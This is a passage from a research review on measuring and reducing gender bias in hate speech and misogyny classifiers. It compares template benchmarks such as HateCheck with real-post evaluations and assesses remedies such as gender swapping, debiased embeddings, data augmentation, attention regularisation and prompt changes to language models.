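Mistakes like these make a gender gap look smaller because they put some texts about women in the men's group and some texts about men in the women's group. If the misplaced comments are typical of their real group, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 6.6 with pattern extraction at the error rates in the table. Neither method recognises names, so both skip posts that attack a woman by name without using a gendered word.

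### Real posts and templates compared

Sobhani and Delany then used pattern extraction, which finds more texts, to test BERT on three collections: the sexist and racist tweets Sobhani had used in 2023; the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, with "hateful" and "offensive" merged; and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. They held back a fifth of each collection for testing and averaged the results over three random splits. They also ran each classifier on 1,480 template sentences modelled on those of Park and colleagues.

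Average class accuracy is another name for balanced accuracy, so random guessing would score about 50%. The last two columns come from the class gap on real posts.

| Training posts | Average class accuracy, real posts | Average class accuracy, templates | Extra errors on harmless posts about women, in points | Extra abuse caught in posts about women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist and racist tweets | 82.7% | 68.6% | 8.6 | 9.3 |
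| Davidson and colleagues | 93.0% | 73.0% | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| SBIC | 80.8% | 78.5% | 10.9 | 3.3 |

All three classifiers wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless posts about women than of those about men, and they also caught a larger share of the abusive posts about women. Template tests with the first two collections had shown the same pattern in a recurrent network. This is fairly good evidence that the direction of a gender gap found with templates can carry over to real posts from the same source as the training data.

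Sobhani and Delany report only accuracy on the templates, not the difference between women and men, so their results are of little use for judging the size of the gap. They call the accuracy on templates very poor for all three collections and conclude that the sentences don't reflect real content. That is reasonable for the two tweet collections, where accuracy fell by 14 and 20 points, but less so for SBIC, where it fell by only 2.3. Different templates might also have given different results, since Seshadri and colleagues found that scores on templates vary with the wording.

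The figures for real posts are also less reliable than they look. Only 5.1% of the harmless tweets in the collection by Davidson and colleagues were identified as being about women, or roughly 42 per test set, so a gap of 8.3 points amounts to three or four tweets. The other two gaps are more reliable because they are based on about 270 and 300 harmless posts about women per test set.

### The word and the subject

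A gap in error rates between real posts about women and real posts about men has more than one possible cause, because people say different things about each. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts that discuss sexism or quote an insult and 5% of other harmless posts, and that both rates are the same whether the posts are about women or men. The figures below are invented.

| Harmless posts | Discussing sexism or quoting an insult | Other | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
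|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 about women | 300 | 700 | 120 + 35 = 155 | 15.5% |
| 1,000 about men | 60 | 940 | 24 + 47 = 71 | 7.1% |

The gap is 8.4 points, about as large as the ones Sobhani and Delany measured, although the word "woman" doesn't affect this classifier's output. A template test that only swapped the words would show no gap. Conversely, a classifier whose output does depend on the word may show no gap on real posts if the posts about women are otherwise easier to classify.

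The cause makes no difference to someone whose post about being harassed has just been removed from a website, but the developer needs to know it to choose a fix. The classifier in the table needs to learn the difference between quoting an insult and making one, so adding harmless sentences with the word "woman" to its training data would do little to help.

The mix of sentences affects the results even within HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, most of the differences in false positives shrank towards zero on the shared frames, while the differences in missed hate speech remained.

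Researchers can also change only the identity term in a real post, as *Lost in Moderation* did with HateXplain posts. The average effect of a female term was small. But the effects of identity terms in general varied more in the 9,190 pairs made from these posts than in the 25,738 pairs made from templates, probably because the rest of the post interacts with the term. These effects were also larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A sentence full of insults already scores close to the maximum, so the identity term can't raise the score much.

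This method has its own weakness, a shortage of harmless posts. In HateXplain, 85% of the posts containing the neutral identity terms were labelled as hate speech.

### Comments that people labelled

Searching for words misses comments that refer to a group in other ways, such as one about "same-sex marriage". Borkan and colleagues avoided this by having people read the comments. Raters judged the toxicity of 1.8 million comments from online forums and, for 450,000 of them, also answered questions such as which genders the comment referred to. The set has 53,429 comments that mention women, 13.7% of them toxic, and 44,484 that mention men, 15.0% of them toxic.

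*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives two examples from this collection. "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a toxicity of 0, and "This bitch is nuts. Who would read a book by a woman" has 0.83. Few template sentences are like the first example, which is harmless but not kind.

Borkan and colleagues ran two versions of Perspective on these comments and on Dixon and colleagues' templates. On template sentences with "female", the first version scored almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC and a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and a BNSP AUC of 0.97. The results for "male" were the same. On the real comments, the AUCs were lower and varied more between groups, which Borkan and colleagues describe as more unintended bias. Part of the drop may not be bias, since real comments are harder to classify and their labels are less certain.

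The groups with the worst results were much the same on the templates and the real comments. Harmless comments about gay people scored too high for toxicity on both. On the real comments, Borkan and colleagues list Black, gay and Jewish people as the groups with the most bias towards toxicity, and men, Christians and Asian people as those with the least. Women are on neither list. Templates therefore seem good at finding a severe problem with a particular word, but they can show no problem for groups that a classifier treats less well in practice.

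A later benchmark gives the error rates for women and men. *WILDS* (2020) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this collection and tested it on about 134,000 comments. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five training runs.

| Comments that mention | Harmless comments labelled correctly | Toxic comments labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Men | 88.4% | 75.1% |
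| Muslims | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ people | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Black people | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 10.0% of the harmless comments about women and 11.6% of those about men, a small difference in women's favour. It also missed slightly more of the toxic comments about women, but that difference is within the variation between training runs. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) used the same comments and likewise found the highest false positive rates on comments about gay people, Muslims, Jewish people and Black people.

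Sobhani and Delany found gaps of 8 to 11 points against women with a very similar classifier. Differences in the data probably explain the contrast. In all three of their collections, posts about women made up at least twice as large a share of the abusive posts as of the harmless ones. In the news comments, a mention of women was a slightly weaker sign of toxicity than a mention of men. A result from one collection, real or artificial, therefore can't be assumed to hold for hate speech classifiers in general.

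The labels on the news comments also limit what the comments can show about missed abuse. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out that the label "female" on a toxic comment means only that the comment mentions women. The insult may be aimed at a male politician whose wife is also mentioned. So the 73.7% in the table doesn't measure how much of the abuse against women the classifier caught. Templates are better for this because the people who write them know who the target is.

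### Do the two kinds of test rank classifiers alike?

A developer choosing between two classifiers needs to know whether the one with the smaller gap on templates will also have the smaller gap on real posts. No study appears to have answered this for gender bias in hate speech classifiers.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares bias on real and artificial sentences for other tasks, including sentiment analysis and fake news detection. It calculates a bias score for each person, media outlet or profession on both kinds of sentence, then measures the correlation between the two sets of scores. Someone could do the same for hate speech by measuring the gender gap of twenty or thirty classifiers on templates and on real posts, then correlating the two sets of results.

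The existing comparisons are about overall performance. In the Italian misogyny competition that Fersini and colleagues organised, Jigsaw's two entries did almost equally well on real tweets, but the second did much better on the score that was half based on templates. In *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*, Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan (2020) attribute the difference to the second entry's training data, which included the organisers' template sentences and 11,000 Wikipedia sentences. The first entry had trained on neither.

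The single models that Lees and colleagues show had AUCs of about 0.9 on real tweets. If the first entry did about as well on tweets, it must have done no better than chance on the templates. That would mean it could recognise misogyny in tweets but not in sentences like "nonne belle". Lees and colleagues warn against judging bias from synthetic data alone.

Results from their ten component models support the same conclusion. The models had the same design and differed mainly in which tenth of the training data each left out. For most of the identity terms, nine of them had subgroup AUCs of around 0.9 or higher on the templates. The remaining model had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.52 for every term.

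In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how well classifiers perform on HateCheck and on ordinary tweets. For each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, they randomly sampled 20,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and had three people label each tweet. They scored classifiers by average precision, which summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Scores averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the random tweets.

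Much of that drop comes from how rare hate speech is in the tweets. Random scores would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful examples, which is about 69% in HateCheck and 0.7% in the tweets. The classifiers did much better than chance on the tweets, but they were still of little use for automatic deletion. In every sample, even the best classifier missed at least half of the hateful tweets or was wrong about at least half of those it flagged.

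For English, HateCheck and the random tweets agree only partly on which classifier is best:

| Classifier | HateCheck | Random English tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 88.5% | 4.6% |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 87.4% | 3.5% |
| Best open-source hate speech classifier | 82.2% | 9.0% |

Perspective ranks first on both HateCheck and real tweets. The open-source classifier ranks last on HateCheck but a close second on the tweets. Its score on those tweets is inflated, though, because Tonneau and colleagues chose it for doing best on them among the open-source candidates. The English sample also had only about 80 hateful tweets, so small differences mean little.

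One analysis of tweets weakly supports HateCheck's finding that some classifiers protect Muslims better than women. Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that the best classifier for each sample failed to place in its top 1% of scores. Hatred based on gender was over-represented among these tweets in 7 of the 12 samples, barely more than the 6 expected by chance, while hatred based on religion was under-represented in 10.

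### What templates leave out

Template sentences are short, direct and complete. Much of what people write about women is none of these.

Misogyny in real posts can be implied. One of the sexist tweets in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025), an entry in a competition on detecting sexism, is from someone who "finds it difficult to watch women's boxing", and it contains no insult or hostile verb. Current language models also have trouble with indirect sexism. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used Claude to look for sexism in speeches about votes for women. Between 77% and 86% of the speeches Claude flagged were sexist, but it found only 43% to 46% of the sexist ones, and patronising praise seemed harder to detect than hostility. These rates may not apply to social media posts, which differ from old speeches. In *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers read a sample of the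 hateful texts that five commercial services had missed, and classed 19% to 28% of them as implicit hate, depending on the service.

**Abuse without an identity term.** An attack on a particular woman may say "you", use her name or call her by an insult. The same researchers found that in 8% to 15% of the missed texts, the writer had replaced the group's usual name with another expression. Sampling real posts by gendered words doesn't solve this problem, because it skips many of the same posts.

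Lees and colleagues list humour, quotation and missing context among the reasons for their system's errors on real Italian tweets. HateCheck includes sentences that quote hate speech to reject it, but each one makes the writer's view plain, which real replies often fail to do. A moderator who read "She had it coming" would need to see the post above it to know whether it was about a lost chess game or a murder. Tonneau and colleagues found many high-scoring replies that might have been hateful but that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

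**Women who belong to other targeted groups.** HateCheck's seven groups include women, Muslims and Black people, but not Muslim women or Black women. A classifier could treat "women" and "Muslims" fairly and still miss abuse of Muslim women, which often draws on stereotypes that apply to neither group alone. Adding "Muslim women" to the existing templates would be easy, but it would test only the combined term, not those stereotypes. The news comment results don't show how classifiers handle this abuse either, because *WILDS* reports each group separately.

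A classifier with similar template scores in two languages can perform very differently on real posts. Perspective's average precision on HateCheck was 96.9% in French and 95.1% in English, but on random tweets it was 37.7% in French and 10.1% in English. Differences in how common hate speech is may explain part of that gap, but nobody could have predicted the gap from the HateCheck scores. Results can also vary between dialects of the same language. When Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra a women-only definition of sexism, its false positives fell by about a quarter on Moroccan comments but did not fall on Saudi ones.

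### Women as authors

Identity terms can't show how a classifier treats what women write, so Marcé and Poliak (2022), in *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*, added an author to 860 real, labelled tweets by starting each with a phrase such as "Vanessa tweeted" or "Matthew tweeted". Using 212 names and pronouns, they produced 182,320 texts. They ran three classifiers on them: a simple one that averages the numbers that represent the words in a tweet, a recurrent network and BERT.

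| Classifier | Flagged with male names | Flagged with female names | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 26.60% | 26.14% | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network | 28.39% | 28.04% | 0.35 |
| BERT | 26.60% | 26.11% | 0.49 |

All three classifiers flagged slightly more tweets with male names, by the equivalent of three or four tweets out of 860. The difference was statistically significant for the word average and BERT, but Marcé and Poliak think the significance may be due to the large number of texts, and they consider the results encouraging. For the first two classifiers, the choice of name mostly made no difference, as 158 of the 212 names and pronouns had exactly the same average effect on the score.

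The test shows that these classifiers hardly react to an author's name. It can't show whether the classifiers make more mistakes on women's posts, because each "Vanessa" tweet has the same text as a "Matthew" tweet. Moderation systems don't usually receive the author's name as part of the text. A better test would use posts whose authors had stated their gender, as Smirnov and colleagues did for emotions.

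### From error rates to harm

Even when error rates are measured accurately on real posts, the number of people affected also depends on how many hateful and harmless posts there are. Suppose a site gets a million posts a day that mention women, and 0.7% of them are hateful, the average share that Tonneau and colleagues found for all tweets. That makes 7,000 hateful posts and 993,000 harmless ones. If the false negative rate for women is 8.3 points higher than for other groups, as in Hy4's results on HateCheck, the site misses about 580 more hateful posts a day than it would at the other groups' rate. If the false positive rate is only one point higher, the site wrongly flags about 9,900 more harmless posts a day.

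The first gap looks eight times as serious as the second on a template test, but the second affects 17 times as many posts on this site. The second gap isn't necessarily worse, since a threat that stays online may do far more damage than a harmless post that waits an hour for approval. The error rates alone aren't enough to compare the harm from the two gaps.

What happens to a flagged post matters as much. *Lost in Moderation* describes several arrangements. A small blog may delete every post that scores above a threshold. A larger site may send only the posts near the threshold to a moderator, or show moderators the score as a guide. A platform can also hold a post temporarily, put a warning on it, restrict it by age or country, or stop recommending it. A false positive silences the writer if the post is deleted, but may go unnoticed if the platform only stops recommending it.

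Human review reduces the harm from false positives, but it is expensive. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators who read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most of the samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. Because moderators can read only some of the posts, bias in the scores also affects which ones they read. If hateful posts about women score lower than equally hateful posts about other groups, moderators miss more of them. If harmless posts about women score too high, moderators read them instead of hateful posts.

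## Does closing the gap on templates make a classifier fairer?

A remedy can close the gap on templates without making the classifier much fairer. Researchers have tried changing the training data, word embeddings, training procedure and prompt. One combination of remedies almost eliminated the gap between women and men, but the classifier probably still mislabelled more than a third of the template sentences. Other remedies made classifiers less sensitive to gendered words but did not reliably narrow the gap in errors on real comments.

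### Equal errors and few errors

Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the classifiers they had trained on sexist tweets:

- **Debiased embeddings.** They replaced word2vec with its gender-debiased version.
- **Gender swapping.** They added copies of the training tweets with male and female words exchanged, and kept the labels.
- **Training first on a less biased dataset.** They trained the network on the larger collection of abusive tweets, replaced its final layer, and then trained it more slowly on the sexist tweets.

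These are some of the results:

| Network | Remedy | AUC, held-out tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | none | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU | swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| GRU | debiased embeddings and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| GRU | abusive tweets first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| GRU | all three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |
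| GRU with attention | none | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
| GRU with attention | all three | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

Park and colleagues call debiased embeddings with swapping on the plain GRU their most effective remedy, because it cut FNED by 98% and FPED by 89%. But the AUC on the templates rose only from 0.633 to 0.667, so the classifier was still not much better than guessing. If they set the threshold on the templates, the error rates were roughly these:

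| Plain GRU, estimated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences about women, wrongly flagged | 53% | 38% |
| Harmless sentences about men, wrongly flagged | 28% | 38% |
| Abusive sentences about women, missed | 25% | 38% |
| Abusive sentences about men, missed | 56% | 38% |

By this estimate, the errors became equal for women and men, but the share of wrong labels fell only from about 40% to 38%. For women, false positives fell but the classifier missed more abuse. The opposite happened for men.

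The GRU with attention and all three remedies has an FNED of 0.055, nine times as large as the plain GRU's, but its error rate is probably about 17%, judging by its AUC of 0.912. For both women and men, it probably made fewer than half as many errors as the plain GRU. Someone who chose between the two classifiers by FNED would pick the worse one.

Swapping closed most of the gap but hardly improved the AUC on the templates. Training first on abusive tweets improved the AUC of both GRUs but left most of the gap. It hardly improved the CNN's AUC, which reached only 0.703 on the templates even with all three remedies.

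Some of the gain in AUC may come from a change in what the classifier detects. Abuse of anyone counts in both the abusive tweets and the templates. A sexism classifier that starts to flag "You are a disgusting man" will score better on the templates without getting better at detecting sexism. The AUC on held-out sexist tweets fell by more than three points with all three remedies, and Park and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two tasks is a reason.

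### Gender swapping on real posts

Swapping makes words for women and words for men equally strong signs of abuse, but they are still signs of abuse. In SBIC, one of the collections Sobhani and Delany used, posts about women made up 18% of the abusive posts and 9% of the harmless ones. For men, the figures were 18% and 14%. If swapping turned every post about one gender into a post about the other, each gender would make up 18% of the abusive posts and 11.5% of the harmless ones. A mention of women would become a weaker sign of abuse than before, and a mention of men a stronger one. Template tests of gender can't reveal this side effect if every sentence mentions a woman or a man.

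Sobhani and Delany compared two versions of swapping on real posts. The full version copies every training post, even if it has no words to swap. The selective version copies only the posts where their pattern search finds a gender.

| Training posts | Extra errors on harmless posts about women, in points: no remedy | Full swapping | Selective swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist and racist tweets | 8.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
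| Davidson and colleagues | 8.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| SBIC | 10.9 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Both versions narrowed the gap in all three collections, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Selective swapping did better in two of the three, even though it increased the SBIC training set from 28,000 posts to only 36,000, while full swapping increased it to 56,000. One possible reason is that full swapping also duplicates posts without gendered words, so the rebalanced posts have no more influence on training than before.

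This is the best evidence that swapping can narrow a gap outside templates. For the tweets from Davidson and colleagues, though, the improvement amounts to one or two harmless posts about women per test set. In SBIC, where the gap shrank most, accuracy on all harmless posts stayed almost the same (77.7% before, 77.6% after selective swapping). Sobhani and Delany don't give separate rates for women and men, so the gap could have shrunk because the classifier wrongly flagged fewer posts about women or because it wrongly flagged more posts about men.

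Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured sensitivity to gendered words and gaps in errors on the same real comments. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two collections of online comments. To measure sensitivity, they exchanged the gendered words in each comment and recorded how far the classifier's score moved, which is a template test with real comments as the frames. They also compared error rates between comments with female words and comments with male words. Their results allow eight comparisons between a classifier with gender swapping and the same classifier without it:

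| Measure | Fell after swapping | Rose after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when gendered words are exchanged | 8 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 4 | 4 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 3 | 5 |

Swapping always worked as it was designed to, but the gaps in errors grew about as often as they shrank. This is probably because the gendered words had little effect on the classifiers. Even without a remedy, exchanging them moved the score by less than one percentage point on average. One of the BERT classifiers had a 12-point gap in false negative rates, most of which must have come from something else, such as what people say in comments about women and men.

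The gaps in errors are also noisy. Wang and colleagues found that the gaps on one sample of comments were no better than chance at predicting which classifiers would have the smallest gaps on another. The even split in the table is therefore weak evidence that swapping has no effect on these gaps, but better evidence that lower sensitivity to gendered words doesn't guarantee smaller gaps.

### Debiased embeddings on real posts

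To debias embeddings, researchers use pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the direction in which male and female words differ. "Hard" debiasing removes the component along this direction from neutral words, so that "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she". "Soft" debiasing only reduces it. Both methods keep "he" and "she" distinct, so a classifier can still learn from sexist tweets that "she" is a sign of sexism. This may explain why debiased embeddings alone didn't reduce FPED in Park and colleagues' experiment.

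In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Sun, Kim and colleagues tested both methods on real posts with three sets of embeddings. The effect on how much abuse of women the classifier missed, relative to abuse of men, varied in direction. It was statistically significant only with word2vec, where both methods made the classifier miss relatively more abuse of women, with p-values of about 0.04. With so many comparisons, these results could easily be due to chance. The effects on harmless posts by women were also inconsistent.

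Sun and colleagues' word2vec result seems to point in the opposite direction from Park and colleagues' earlier result, although Sun and colleagues see the two as agreeing. Debiased embeddings widened the gap in false positives against women in the earlier study, but made the classifiers less likely to flag abuse of women in the newer one.

They also found that missed abuse of women was related to how close words like "she" were to negative words in the embeddings, not to stereotypes about jobs. Making "nurse" gender-neutral may have little to do with detecting hate speech.

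### Adding examples

Another remedy is to add harmless texts that contain the identity terms. Nozza and colleagues added harmless tweets from another collection until the most unevenly distributed words for women were split between misogynous and harmless tweets in about the same proportion as the whole dataset. In a second version, they also balanced the tweets by length. As a control for each version, they added the same number of randomly chosen tweets.

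| Added tweets | AUC, held-out tweets | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.717 | 0.634 | 17.49 | 20.64 |
| Balanced by term | 0.705 | 0.642 | 9.61 | 18.65 |
| Random | 0.713 | 0.640 | 11.44 | 26.28 |
| Balanced by term and length | 0.700 | 0.644 | 8.80 | 12.42 |
| Random, same number | 0.714 | 0.638 | 12.18 | 26.90 |

Random tweets alone reduced FPED about three quarters as much as tweets balanced by term, and about 60% as much as tweets balanced by term and length. Without this control, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the balancing. The clearest benefit of balancing was in FNED, which fell with balanced tweets but rose with random ones.

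But the false negative rates themselves increased, so the classifiers missed more misogyny. Nozza and colleagues attribute this to adding only harmless examples, which would tend to lower every score while the threshold stayed at 0.5. They say the measure of bias is whether error rates are similar across the terms, not how high the rates are. This follows from the definition of unintended bias, but it means a remedy can count as a success even when the classifier protects women less well.

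*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* studied training examples that people had edited just enough to change the label, whereas gender swapping changes a word but keeps the label. For instance, someone might turn "Women can't drive" into "Some people can't drive", which is no longer sexist. Sen and her co-authors trained sexism classifiers with and without such edits, then tested them on real tweets containing gendered words and on HateCheck's sentences about women.

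| Classifier and test | FPR without edits | FPR with edits | FNR without edits | FNR with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, real tweets | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression, real tweets | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| BERT, HateCheck | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, HateCheck | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, the edited examples always reduced missed sexism and increased false positives. On HateCheck, these two changes nearly cancelled out for BERT, and its balanced accuracy stayed at about 55%. BERT did improve overall on the real tweets, but at these rates, a site where only one post in a hundred is sexist would wrongly flag about 67 more harmless posts for each additional sexist post it caught.

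The example about driving suggests why this happens. The sexist version contains "women" and the harmless version doesn't, so the classifier learns from the pair that the word makes the difference. Edits to the gendered words generally led to the most false positives on HateCheck.

BERT was an exception among the hate speech classifiers in the same study. When it was trained with edited examples, its false positive rate on the whole of HateCheck fell from 0.24 to 0.08, and its false negative rate fell from 0.35 to 0.13. More than half of the edits in that training data changed emotional words, such as "hate" to "love". These edits leave the identity term unchanged, so the classifier has to learn from the rest of the sentence.

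### When the remedy and the test share a word list

Many of these remedies start from a list of words, and the test often uses the same list. Nozza and colleagues balanced their tweets for the words that fill their templates. Sobhani and Delany used the same search to choose which posts to swap and which to test on. Jigsaw trained one of its systems for the Italian misogyny competition on the organisers' template sentences. In these cases, a good result shows that the remedy works for the listed words, but it gives little evidence about words such as "girlfriend" or "feminist", neither of which is on Sobhani and Delany's list.

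In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) point out that this overlap inevitably improves scores on templates. They tested an existing remedy that makes BERT rely less on 24 listed identity terms. With the full list, the average subgroup AUC on Nozza and colleagues' templates was 0.781, compared with 0.710 for ordinary BERT. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, it fell to 0.686, lower than with no remedy. The remedy's results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but we would expect a drop if the benefit depends on the list.

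Their own method, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), needs no list. BERT represents each word by combining information from the whole sentence, using attention weights that add up to 1. If the word "girl" puts nearly all its weight on itself, BERT represents it almost without context. Entropy measures how widely the weights are spread:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ, summed over every word j in the sentence

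In a four-word sentence, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, while four equal weights give 1.39. The method smooths the weights first, which reduces this difference. Training normally minimises the classification error. EAR subtracts a multiple of each layer's average entropy from that error, so training also favours classifiers that use more context for every word.

For English misogyny detection, EAR raised the average subgroup AUC on the templates from 0.710 to 0.801 and slightly improved results on held-out tweets. In Italian, it raised the same measure only from 0.473 to 0.486, which is still worse than random guessing, although the classifier did well on real Italian tweets. Attanasio and colleagues conclude that EAR generalises better across languages than list-based methods, but it barely improved results on the Italian templates.

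They also report the BPSN and BNSP AUCs as averages over all the terms, and for both misogyny datasets the two averages are identical. They have to be identical when every term has the same number of abusive and harmless sentences, because both averages then cover the same pairings of an abusive sentence with one term and a harmless sentence with another. The averages therefore can't show whether EAR reduced false positives or false negatives, which the two measures are meant to distinguish.

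EAR also produces a list of the words for which a classifier uses the least context. For ordinary BERT trained on the Italian tweets, the top ten include "bella" (beautiful) and "bellissima" (very beautiful). This suggests that systems in the Italian competition may have misclassified "nonne belle" partly because of the word for "beautiful", and not only because of the rare word for "grandmothers".

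Wang and colleagues also tested EAR on real comments. In six of eight comparisons, it made the classifier's scores more sensitive to swapping gendered words, and it narrowed the gap in false negative rates in only four. Using more context evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies less on gender.

### Correcting prompted language models

A developer can change a prompted language model's instructions without retraining it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, adding a definition of hate speech that covers sex did not close the gap for women. Wang and colleagues tried a more direct instruction, telling three small models not to rely on stereotypes or biases about gender. The table shows the results before and after adding the instruction, in percentage points, on one of their two collections.

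| Model | Change in score when gendered words are exchanged | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 2.94 → 1.13 | 3.52 → 0.39 | 1.03 → 6.35 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 2.41 → 1.83 | 1.40 → 0.39 | 3.71 → 5.24 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 3.40 → 2.95 | 0.07 → 1.76 | 0.80 → 4.59 |

All three models became less sensitive to gendered words on both collections. The gap in missed abuse grew on one collection but shrank for two of the models on the other. Asking the models to imagine a world without gender bias worked less well, making Llama and the smaller Qwen model more sensitive to gendered words on both collections.

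Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told models to judge texts as a member of the targeted group or as an outsider. They used machine-written texts from ToxiGen, many of them implicitly hateful. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 206 texts about women:

| Prompt | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.5% | 45.7% |
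| "You are" a woman | 1.8% | 59.8% |
| "You are" a man | 1.8% | 68.5% |
| Detailed female persona | 5.3% | 31.5% |
| Detailed male persona | 3.5% | 50.0% |

Gemini missed more hate when told only that it was a woman than when given no persona. The detailed female persona helped, but the system looked up background information on Wikipedia to build its detailed personas. Gajewska and colleagues didn't test that information without a persona, so it may account for much of the improvement.

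The detailed personas reduced errors but made them less equal across groups, the opposite of what swapping did to Park and colleagues' GRU. Without a persona, Gemini missed 46% of the hateful texts about women and an average of 50% of those about the other five groups. With a detailed persona from the targeted group, it missed 32% and 44%. The gap in women's favour grew from about 5 points to 13, partly because Gemini missed more hate against Muslims than before. A platform would also have to know which group a post was about before choosing a persona, which would be hardest for posts that attack women without mentioning them.
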